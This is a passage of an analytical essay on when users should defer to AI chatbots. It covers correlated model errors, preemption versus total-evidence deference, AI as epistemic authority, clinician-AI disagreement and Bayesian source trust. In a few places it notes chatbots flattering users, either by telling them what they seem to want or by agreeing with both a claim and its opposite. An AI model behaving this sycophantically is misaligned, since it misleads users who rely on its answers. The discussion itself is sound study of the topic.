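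Kelly considers a machine that predicts rain as reliably as a human forecaster, with both right about 70% of the time. He thinks the machine's signal is evidence in just the same way as the forecaster's opinion, though he finds it "somewhat desperate" to call the machine a robot peer. The formula uses only reliability, so it applies whether or not the machine counts as a peer.

The harder problem is finding the right value of a. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) estimates that about 96% of first answers were correct when 14 models each answered 70 factual questions. Two other language models did most of the grading, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with their ratings. If a is 0.96, a user who is right 80% of the time has a 0.14 chance of being right when the two disagree. But an average like this includes easy questions that nobody would dispute, and a should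 be the AI's accuracy on questions like the disputed one, which may be much lower. If it is only 60%, the same user's chance is 0.73 and the user should mostly hold firm.

Elga notes that someone can be a peer about arithmetic but not about euthanasia, and AI models vary at least as much. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The answer it gave most often was right on about 48% of graduate-level science questions and 17% of competition mathematics problems. Newer models do far better, but a user still can't assume that a chatbot that is excellent on one subject is a peer on another.

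A chatbot may also agree with a user when a question is worded one way and disagree when it is worded another. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes test prompts that push a model toward a false answer, for instance by attributing it to an official source or to a colleague's memory. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Models sometimes accepted both, which proves an error even if nobody knows the right answer. Users can run the same check by asking the chatbot about the opposite claim. If it agrees with both versions, its original disagreement is weak evidence that the user is wrong.

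An AI that keeps giving the same answer may still be wrong. In Ding's study, 53 people each asked models questions 50 times over. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

### When several AIs agree against you

Suppose a user and three AIs are each right 80% of the time, and all three AIs contradict the user. If all their errors are independent, each AI multiplies the odds against the user by 4. The user's odds of being right start at 4 to 1 and fall to 4 to 64, a chance of about 6%. If the three AIs make identical errors, they count as one, and the user's chance of being right is 50%.

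Kelly makes the same point about people: "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. If a student believes something because a teacher does, the student's belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. Kelly credits Hartry Field with the further point that if two people are bound to respond alike to the same evidence, their shared opinion counts only once, even if neither influenced the other. So when separately built AI models agree, their answers may still not be independent evidence.

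*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The overlap can be larger in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

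AI models share some errors simply because certain wrong answers are tempting, and people fall for them too. For a user, the important question is how often the models are wrong together. A common measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found average correlations of 0.46 on a mix of tests and 0.38 on a harder one, for 15 models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though that is only 17 problems.

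Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar correlation of 0.39 from nine models that judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Kohli calculated that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people were divided, so some shared errors may be defensible readings. But Chen's tests have definite answers and show about as much overlap.

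The highest figure comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is less reliable because the human figures come from earlier research, and because forecasters who all expect the likely outcome will all be wrong when something surprising happens.

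### Is it worth asking a second chatbot?

Suppose a user and two chatbots are each right 80% of the time, and the first chatbot contradicts the user. The user's chance of being right is now 0.5. If the second chatbot's errors were independent of the first's, its agreement with the first would lower that chance to 0.2. A more realistic error correlation is 0.4, which would arise if the chatbots shared a single answer on 40% of questions and answered independently on the rest. Both would then be wrong about 10% of the time and right about 70% of the time, so their agreement would lower the user's chance only to 0.37. In this model, a third chatbot that agreed with them would lower it to 0.35, compared with 0.06 if all three chatbots' errors were independent.

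The second chatbot is more useful if it agrees with the user. The two chatbots' answers then cancel out, and the user's confidence should return to 0.8. This holds however correlated the chatbots are, as long as they are equally accurate and the user's errors are independent of theirs. Correlation only makes such a split less common. A second opinion is therefore worth having mainly because it might expose an error in the first, and agreement between the two should change the user's confidence only a little.

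Switching to another company's chatbot doesn't help much. Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on the mixed tests, and the gap was smaller on the harder test. Polling many chatbots can be worse than asking one good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user can't tell which one without already knowing the law.

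A source that could be wrong for different reasons is a better check than another chatbot. Someone who doubts Grok's count of 267 right-wing incidents will learn more from reading the list of incidents behind it than from getting the same number from two more chatbots.

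## When should an AI's word replace your own judgement?

A woman thinks her rash is an allergy, partly because she ate prawns last night. A diagnostic AI identifies it as an infection, and she knows that the AI is right about rashes far more often than she is. She should clearly become more confident that it is an infection, but it is less clear whether she should weigh her own reasons alongside the AI's diagnosis or disregard them and accept the diagnosis.

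A source is an epistemic authority for someone if it is more likely than they are to be right in some field, which gives them reason to defer to it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should preempt a layperson's own reasons, that is, replace them rather than be added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls the same view about machines "AI preemptionism" and argues against it.

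### The case for preemption

The main argument for preemption, which Lange traces to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if a source reliably does better than you, mixing your own reasons into its verdict will tend to make you less accurate. In the earlier example, the user is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%, with independent errors. Over 100 questions, they should disagree on about 23, and the AI should be right on 19 of those. A user who always follows the AI gets 95 right, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets only 87 or 88.

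This shows whose answer to adopt, but not how confident to be in it. A user who relies only on the AI's verdict will be 95% confident every time, but the AI is right about 99% of the time when the two agree and about 83% of the time when they disagree. A user who also keeps track of their own opinion gives the same 95 correct answers and knows which ones are less certain, which matters when the answer will decide something like whether to have surgery.

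Lange thinks preemption looks even more attractive with AI than with people, because a specialized system doesn't get tired, can improve faster than a doctor gains experience, and has no career or income to protect. The last point doesn't carry over well to chatbots. xAI, which writes Grok's instructions, has commercial interests and an owner with strong opinions.

### Lange's objections

An authority can lack information that the layperson has. The woman with the rash may know that she changed her washing powder on Monday. Lange worries that people who know how well an AI performs will assume it has already taken such information into account, and will come to see it as infallible. This seems more likely with a scanner that has an excellent record than with a chatbot that the user has seen cite a book that doesn't exist.

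The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can also keep members of an irrational community loyal to a bad authority. A cult member who lets the leader's word replace their own reasons gives up the reasons that might have led them to leave. Lange expects AI to make this worse, because algorithms can shape what people read in ways they don't notice, and because AI gives no visible signs of failure. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict the standards of their field, but Lange says AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and give no access to their reasoning. That describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which often hedges and will explain its answers at length. The problem with chatbots is the one Magnus raised, that a confident or hesitant tone may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

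Lange's other objection is that a user who defers to an AI may not understand its answer. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it relied on, and who then stops thinking about the case, doesn't understand the diagnosis. A human colleague could at least have told the doctor what to look for.

A defender of preemption can partly answer this by saying that people can set aside their own reasons about the question while still watching for signs that the source is unreliable. A cult member who did this would still notice that the leader's prophecies kept failing. But combining the two takes some care, and *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says on its authority. The answer also doesn't cover the washing powder, because that is evidence about the rash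 and not about the AI.

### Adding the AI's answer to your own reasons

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason that joins the user's other reasons. This resembles Kelly's view of disagreement between peers, but here the AI starts with an advantage. Lange turns it into a rule. The user should defer to an AI that is an established authority in the field, except in four situations:

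- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The rule is closer to preemption than the theory behind it is, because in the theory the user weighs everything together, while under the rule they either defer or don't. In practice, though, a user who follows the rule has to keep their own reasons in mind, because otherwise they couldn't tell when an exception applies.

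The exception for new evidence is the most useful with chatbots, which often know nothing about the user's situation except what the user types. It is also the easiest to abuse, since almost anyone who dislikes an answer can think of something the AI may have missed. In the example of the 100 questions, the user is right in only 4 of the 23 disagreements. If they override the AI five times, their score rises from 95 to 96 if they are right three times, but falls to 94 if they are right only twice. Overriding the AI therefore raises the score only if the user is right more than half the time, and most people have never checked whether they are.

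Lange also suggests giving the AI the missing information and asking again. This is often better than overriding it, because the AI may be able to assess how much the new fact matters. The woman should mention the washing powder without saying she suspects an allergy, since some chatbots tend to give users the answers they seem to want.

Lange claims that the total evidence view helps experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. This is plausible but uncertain, since a radiologist who defers by default and looks for exceptions gets less practice at reading scans than one who reads every scan first. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, are concerned with phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. They think people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligent AI's output whenever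 possible. Their advice doesn't settle what to do when a person's own reasoning conflicts with the AI's output.

By Lange's own standard, few current systems are authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Lange thinks some medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot has no single validated field, so the first exception may apply to many of the questions people ask it.

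### Can an AI be an authority at all?

Some philosophers think that an AI can't be an authority. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a field than a novice. Knowledge requires belief, and LLMs arguably have no beliefs. Rico Hauswald (2025) replied that people's relationship to an LLM is still much like a novice's relationship to an expert. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) summarizes the three options this leaves: deny that LLMs are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, users defer to an LLM when they treat its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to adopt the beliefs they suggest. This is justified if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth. Bell explains that Hauswald supports the change with cases in which people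 already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify.

Mizrahi objects that LLMs don't merit the respect owed to an authority because they are "bullshit machines", in Frankfurt's sense of being indifferent to truth. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, since sailors were right to act on barometer readings even though a barometer is also indifferent to truth.

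Mizrahi also argues, much as Sparrow and Flenady do, that LLMs can't take responsibility for what they say. This doesn't make their answers less likely to be true, but a patient may reasonably want more from a doctor's answer than that it's probably true, and the debate about AI in medicine is largely about this.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high accuracy makes an AI an expert. They say expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But when a person uses an AI skilfully, the two can form a "hybrid" agent that is both an expert and an authority, and they think people should ask whether to trust this hybrid. According to the *New Publication* notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI systems, including LLMs, only "weak authority" in certain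 contexts.

Hauswald could agree with Ferrario and colleagues about how often a system is right and still disagree about what to call it. The disagreement matters in practice when a question is unusual. Someone who understands skin disease can often tell that a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern. A system that only matches patterns may still give its usual answer, and its record on ordinary patients won't reveal the problem. The hybrid proposal relies on the human to notice such cases, which only works if that person understands the field. A dermatologist with an AI may be an expert hybrid, but the woman with the rash probably doesn't know enough to form one.

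Boisseau (2026) argued against comparing AI to experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show only that an AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think that one system can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. That seems right for chatbots, which users can test like an instrument and question like an expert.

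### When a doctor and an AI disagree

Medicine is a useful test case because someone has to decide and then answer for the decision. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider using a diagnostic AI in place of a second doctor. When two doctors disagree, they can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need more tests. Kempt and Nagel think that this can't happen with an AI. The doctor in charge can't ignore the AI's diagnosis, but can't correct a mistake by discussing it with the AI either. Adjusting the system's settings until it gives a sensible answer would defeat the purpose of a second opinion, because the doctor would only be confirming their own. So the doctor must accept or reject the AI's diagnosis without being able to establish whether it is right.

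Kempt and Nagel compare this to a doctor asking a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before explaining why. They say the doctor may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's initial one, the doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor. Otherwise, no further step is needed. The doctor has to make a diagnosis before consulting the AI, which limits overreliance and keeps diagnostic skills in use. Kempt and Nagel accept that this gives up much of the speed that makes AI attractive. They also make an exception for places without doctors, where getting some diagnosis matters more than deciding who is responsible for it.

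The rule settles who is responsible, but it doesn't always favour the likelier diagnosis. Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both doctors disagree with the AI, they have about a 46% chance of being right, and less if they share training and blind spots. A hospital that always sided with the two doctors would then choose the less likely diagnosis because someone can answer for it. Kempt and Nagel might accept this, since they think an AI's accuracy can decide a disagreement but can't resolve it. Many patients would probably prefer the likelier diagnosis.

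Their claim that a doctor can't reason with an AI is also out of date. They were writing about systems that return a diagnosis with, at most, a statistical summary of the features behind it. A doctor can ask an LLM for its reasons and raise objections. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but the doctor can still check them. For example, it is useful to learn that a drug the patient takes can cause the same symptoms, wherever the suggestion came from.

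Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, dispute the other half of the rule. Kempt and Nagel hold that when a second opinion confirms a doctor's diagnosis, the doctor usually has no reason to suspect a mistake. Jongsma and Sand reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and they can find out only by comparing their reasons. A doctor can't do that with an opaque AI, so the doctor would need a third opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Using the AI would then slow diagnosis, which Jongsma and Sand see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

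How much this matters depends on how often the doctor and the AI are wrong together. Suppose each gets 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses right. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 180 patients, who go to a second doctor, and are both wrong about only 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they disagree about 108 patients and are both wrong about 46. An AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses could easily share some of their mistakes. Even so, 46 missed errors are better than the 100 the doctor would make alone, so Jongsma and Sand go too far if they mean that every agreement needs a further opinion. A hospital could have a second doctor check a random sample of the agreements to learn how many errors get through.

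Jongsma and Sand prefer to make AI easier to interpret and to train doctors to supervise it, for instance by watching for declining accuracy or poor data. They admit that opacity is less worrying in simple tasks such as judging skin cancer by its appearance.

In a later paper with Giorgia Pozzi, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026), they find shortcomings in all three of the usual policies: deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking another doctor. They argue that one must first ask what kind of disagreement it is and what role the AI plays, and that disagreement can itself be valuable. For example, an AI and a doctor might disagree about whether a lump is malignant, or about whether to operate on a frail 88-year-old who has said she wants to stay at home. The AI's accuracy record is directly relevant to the first question but much less so to the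 second, which depends partly on what she values. Disagreement about the operation may be useful because it prompts the doctor to ask her again.

### When the experts are in doubt too

So far we have taken the AI's accuracy as given. Measuring it means comparing the AI's answers with correct ones, which often come from experts. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, but for many other questions the answers counted as correct are the opinions of a panel of specialists. Lange mentions in a footnote that other researchers have criticized training and testing AI on experts' judgements.

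Suppose a panel of experts answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and an AI gives the same answer as the panel 95% of the time. The AI is right only 85% of the time if every mismatch is its own mistake, but 95% of the time if every mismatch is the panel's. Its agreement with the panel is the same in both cases, so measuring agreement can show that an AI is a good stand-in for the experts, but not that anyone should follow it when it contradicts them.

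A user who doubts the experts has even less reason to be impressed. If someone thinks that election officials falsify results, a chatbot's perfect score against the official results shows them only that it repeats the officials. Neither preemption nor the total evidence view implies that this person should defer, because both apply only to a source that the person already recognizes as an authority. The person still needs a better basis for the doubt than disliking the results. Sometimes people can test a claim without relying on experts, as when those who distrust meteorologists see for themselves whether it rained. They have no equally simple way to check a national vote count, or how many attacks each political side has committed since 2016.

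Under Lange's third exception, a user should stop deferring to an AI when experts disagree, but only if the dissenting authority is about as reliable as the AI. Without that condition, nobody would defer to an AI about vaccines, because one can find someone with a doctorate to dispute almost anything. But to apply the condition, the user has to judge the dissenters' track records, which is the sort of task that led them to ask an authority.

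Even if a chatbot can't tell which experts are right, it might still be much better than the user at reporting which experts hold which view and why. A user can defer to it about the state of the debate and keep their own opinion, or none, about the answer. This only works if the chatbot reports the disagreement instead of downplaying it. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that using expert consensus to guide AI systems risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, whether AIs or experts, and prefers to let people contest claims in public debate. That is a reason for chatbots to show dissent where it exists, but not to present every dissenter as equally credible, which would mislead a patient about vaccines as badly as hiding a real dispute would.

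## Why do people who trust different sources judge the same AI answer differently?

Someone who distrusts election officials will probably distrust a chatbot that agrees with the officials, while someone who trusts them will think better of it for the same answer. Both may be reasoning carefully, because people who start with different opinions can draw opposite conclusions about an AI from the same answer.

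Suppose Anna and Ben ask a chatbot which side has committed more political violence in the United States since 2016, and it answers that the right has. Call this claim H. Before asking, Anna gave H a credence of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.1, based on what they had read. Both thought the chatbot was 70% likely to be reliable on such questions, meaning right 90% of the time, and 30% likely to be guessing, meaning right half the time.

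### Learning about the fact and the source together

Ben can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to compare how often a reliable chatbot and a guessing one would give this answer. In 1,000 cases like this one, he would expect the chatbot to be reliable in 700. H is true in 70 of those, and the chatbot correctly asserts it in 63. H is false in the other 630, and the chatbot wrongly asserts it in 63. In the remaining 300 cases the chatbot is guessing, and it asserts H in 150. So Ben would expect to hear H in 276 cases, and the chatbot is reliable in only 126 of them. His trust, meaning his probability that the chatbot is reliable, should fall from 0.7 to 0.46.

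For any starting credence h and starting trust t, the new values are:

New trust = t[0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)] / {t[0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)] + 0.5(1 − t)}

New credence in H = h[0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)] / {h[0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)] + (1 − h)[0.1t + 0.5(1 − t)]}

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in H before the answer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Credence in H after the answer | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Trust before the answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
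| Trust after the answer | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Trust after a second such claim | 0.86 | 0.23 |

The chatbot's answer makes Ben think H is more likely, but it also makes him trust the chatbot less. The answer is some evidence for H, but because he thought H was unlikely, it is also evidence that the chatbot is guessing.

In the last row, the chatbot has also made a claim about a different question, to which Anna and Ben again give credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Ben now also gives less weight to the first answer, and his credence in H falls back from 0.28 to 0.19. After five such claims, Anna's trust would be 0.97 and Ben's 0.01, although they began with the same trust in the chatbot and heard the same answers.

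A listener with a credence of 0.5 in H would keep their trust in the chatbot at 0.7. Christensen's independence requirement would leave Ben in roughly the same position, since he would have to set aside his own reasoning about H when judging the chatbot. In the Bayesian model, his opinion about H affects his trust. Which approach is better depends on where he got that opinion. If he has gone through a list of attacks himself, it would be odd to ignore what he found. But if he picked up his opinion from friends who would have said the same whatever the facts were, it is a poor test of the chatbot.

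An improbable claim isn't always a reason to distrust its source. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* points out that otherwise a witness would lose credibility just by reporting the result of a fair lottery. If a chatbot says that ticket 417 won out of 1,000, the claim started with a probability of 0.001, but a guessing chatbot would also have named that ticket only once in 1,000 times. So the answer doesn't help to tell a reliable chatbot from a guessing one. Ben's trust, by contrast, falls because he thinks a guessing chatbot is more likely than a reliable one to assert H.

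### When an assertion counts against itself

If the chatbot might be biased and wrong 80% of the time, rather than just guessing, its assertion of H can make a listener less confident in H. A listener who gives H even odds and thinks bias 70% likely expects the chatbot to assert H with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 if H is true, and 0.59 if H is false. When the chatbot asserts H, this listener's credence in H should therefore drop from 0.5 to 0.41. A second listener who also starts at 0.5 but thinks bias only 30% likely should rise to 0.69, so the two disagree about H only after the chatbot answers. The assertion lowers a listener's credence in H whenever the listener thinks bias more than about 57% likely.

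Few chatbots are wrong 80% of the time, even on politics. A slanted chatbot is more likely to favour one side's answer whether or not it is true. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or a partisan that asserts the claim 95% of the time regardless of the truth. If the chatbot asserts the claim, the listener's credence in it should rise only to 0.64, but if the chatbot denies it, their credence should fall to 0.14. An answer that goes against a source's supposed slant is more informative. People who expected Grok to share Musk's politics therefore had extra reason to believe it when it answered that the right had been more violent. Those who thought it was repeating the legacy media had expected that answer and learned little from it.

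### The published models

Philosophers developed models of this kind for witnesses and measuring instruments. In the best-known model, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows sources to be anywhere from always right to always wrong. The model in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* assumes that sources are more accurate than a coin toss but not perfect, and that their reports don't influence one another. That last assumption suits separate witnesses better than chatbots trained on much the same text.

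If an unreliable source just guesses, a single answer moves everyone's credence in the same direction, but two sources that contradict each other can move people's credences in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot asserts H and a newspaper denies it, and Anna and Ben both start with even odds. Anna thinks it 80% likely that the chatbot is reliable and 30% likely that the newspaper is, and Ben thinks the reverse. With the same accuracies as before, Anna's credence in H rises to 0.74 and Ben's falls to 0.26. This case is probably more realistic than that of a single answer, because few people hear about politics only from a chatbot.

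*Change My View?* (2026) describes a more general model by Freeborn, in which people also have background beliefs such as ideologies. Even if people agree on how their beliefs bear on one another and on how reliable the shared evidence is, they can still split into factions because their prior beliefs differ.

### Do people judge sources this way?

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested this with short, mostly unpolitical claims. For example, some participants read that a good remedy for a severe cough was lots to drink, and others read that it was valium. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In one pair of experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Reliable speakers raised the rating by about 1.8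 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second, while unreliable speakers lowered it by 0.7 and 1.7.

In the other pair, participants rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the claim. Expected claims raised the rating by about half a point in both groups. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points among 131 people, many of them from a Swedish university, but had no clear effect among 79 online workers. So the evidence is good that people trust a source more when it tells them what they already believe, but weaker that they trust it less when it surprises them.

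Participants rated a claim lower after learning that an unreliable speaker had made it. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that people can treat what a source says as evidence against the claim, as Olsson and Angere's model allows. But participants first saw the claim with no speaker, and may have imagined an ordinary person making it. Learning that it came from a drug addict could then have removed some of the claim's support without counting as evidence against it.

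### How a small bias becomes a large difference in trust

Anna and Ben began with opposite opinions about H, but a much smaller difference can lead people to trust very different sources. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) models people who never find out the true answers and judge each source by how well it matches their own reasoning. Their reasoning leans slightly towards their party, but they believe it doesn't.

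As a simplified example, suppose Clara's hunches about the news have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with her party's line, and the party line has no correlation with the truth. She knows her hunches are weak, so she expects even a perfect source to have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. A source that repeats the party line has a correlation of 0.1 with them, half of what she expects from a perfect source. She concludes that the source's correlation with the truth is 0.5, when it is really zero. If her hunches were better, the same bias would mislead her less.

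In Gentzkow and colleagues' full model, people can come to trust unreliable sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and can become overconfident in their own judgement. Seeing a diverse range of sources may not help, and can make disagreement worse, because people judge those sources with the same biased reasoning. Gentzkow and colleagues offer the model as one explanation for findings such as those of a 2020 Pew survey, in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it.

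The same could happen to someone who tries several chatbots on political questions and keeps the one whose answers seem most sensible. That method works well for recipes, because the user can taste the result, but in politics the user may never learn which answers were wrong.

### Echo chambers and partisan trust

Sources also tell people which other sources to believe. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) models a learner who relies on a source that also rates other testimony. If the learner listens only to testimony that the source approves of, the testimony and the source's ratings support each other. Repeated Bayesian updating can then leave the learner unable to take contrary evidence seriously.

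The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in a bubble don't hear the other side, and hearing it may be enough to change their minds. People in an echo chamber do hear it, but have learned to distrust whoever tells it, especially if their leaders predicted what outsiders would say. Suppose a commentator tells Ben that a chatbot is rigged to blame the right, and Ben thinks this is 70% likely. He expects a rigged chatbot to assert H 90% of the time. Since his credence in H is 0.1, he expects an honest chatbot that is right 90% of the time to assert H only 18% of the time. When the chatbot asserts H, Ben should treat the answer mostly as confirmation of the commentator's warning. He should become 92% confident that the chatbot is rigged, while his credence in H should rise only to 0.13. Ben's mistake, if he made one, was to trust the commentator,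 who could have issued the same warning about an honest chatbot.

Regina Rini, another philosopher, argues that a person can reasonably give extra credence to others with the same political affiliation. These allies tend to share the person's values, so from that person's point of view they are more likely to be right about what is good or important. The argument seems most plausible for questions that depend partly on values, such as whether a riot counts as political violence. It gives much less support for trusting an ally's count of deaths once everyone has agreed on what to count.

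### Could Anna and Ben both be reasonable?

The models show that Anna and Ben can revise their opinions correctly and still disagree, but they don't show whether the two should have held their initial opinions. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that people who can't evaluate a claim themselves should consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. Anna and Ben both do that, so consistency isn't enough to make them agree.

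According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim, such as believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgement. On a stricter version, it justifies only one exact degree of confidence. Permissivists think the same evidence can sometimes justify different attitudes. If uniqueness is true and Anna and Ben had the same evidence, at least one of them was unreasonable before the chatbot answered. The philosopher Roger White argues that if the same evidence permitted either of two opposing beliefs, weighing it would be no better than taking a pill that produced one of them at random. Permissivists can reply that people may reasonably have different standards, for example about how much risk of error to accept, and that a belief that meets a person's own standards isn't random.

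This dispute matters less for Anna and Ben because they have spent years reading different things. Even if uniqueness is true, they could both be reasonable, just as two jurors could be if each had heard only half the witnesses. They could tell each other what they have read, but if Ben regards Anna's newspapers as propaganda, he will give their reports less weight than she does.

### Deep disagreement

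Fogelin argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985) that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share enough background beliefs and ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples than George Brett in a given season can check a record book. The book may contain mistakes, but a fan who asked why anyone should trust record books at all would seem bizarre. In a deep disagreement, the parties have no shared equivalent of the record book, because they differ over the basic principles they would use to settle the dispute. Fogelin concludes that such disagreements "cannot be resolved through the use of argument", even when both sides are unbiased and consistent.

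Fogelin's main examples are abortion and affirmative action, where people can accept all the same facts and still disagree. Quarrels about a chatbot's answer are often about the facts themselves. But no source on political violence is as widely accepted as baseball's record book, and Ben's friends won't find it bizarre that he doubts a think tank's database. Fogelin adds that a disagreement can be heated, or impossible to resolve, without being deep. If court records would change Ben's mind, he and Anna share a standard that they haven't used yet.

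Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that both sides can rationally resolve even a deep disagreement by suspending judgement. Suspending judgement may be right when neither side can defend its principles to the other, but it won't satisfy users who asked a chatbot because they wanted the answer. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, observes that Feldman sees the principles themselves as the obstacle, whereas scholars of argumentation tend to see the obstacle as a lack of common ground. The second view is more hopeful for Anna and Ben, because they may find some common ground on another question.

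### How a novice can choose between experts

Anna and Ben also have to decide which experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each
- what others say about their expertise, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
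- their track records

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but might notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. A fluent chatbot can also look better informed than it is.

The number of experts on each side can also mislead, because experts who merely copy an opinion add no evidence for it. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first expert's opinion when it is right than when it is wrong. So he wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

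A source's interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Both sides of a dispute can use such evidence without first agreeing about the drug. With a chatbot, though, Anna may worry about the interests of its owner, while Ben worries about those of the journalists whose articles it learned from. Credentials have a similar problem, since a degree impresses only people who trust the university.

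Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts. Although judging an expert's past answers seems to take expertise, he argues that a novice can check some of them because a question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that the novice doesn't.

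### Is it really just motive?

One objection to the Bayesian account is that people reject unwelcome answers because they don't want them to be true. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a large literature on such motivated reasoning, and evidence that people underestimate their own biases. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view. Different trust in the two sources doesn't easily explain this, because participants had no prior reason to trust one unknown study more than the other. But in 1996, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that only a minority of people polarized in this way.

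Motive can't be the whole explanation either. Collins and colleagues' participants trusted a speaker more after an expected claim about cough remedies, a topic in which hardly anyone has a political stake. The two explanations are also compatible. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, a small bias, which could come from motive, grows as people update their beliefs in an otherwise correct way.

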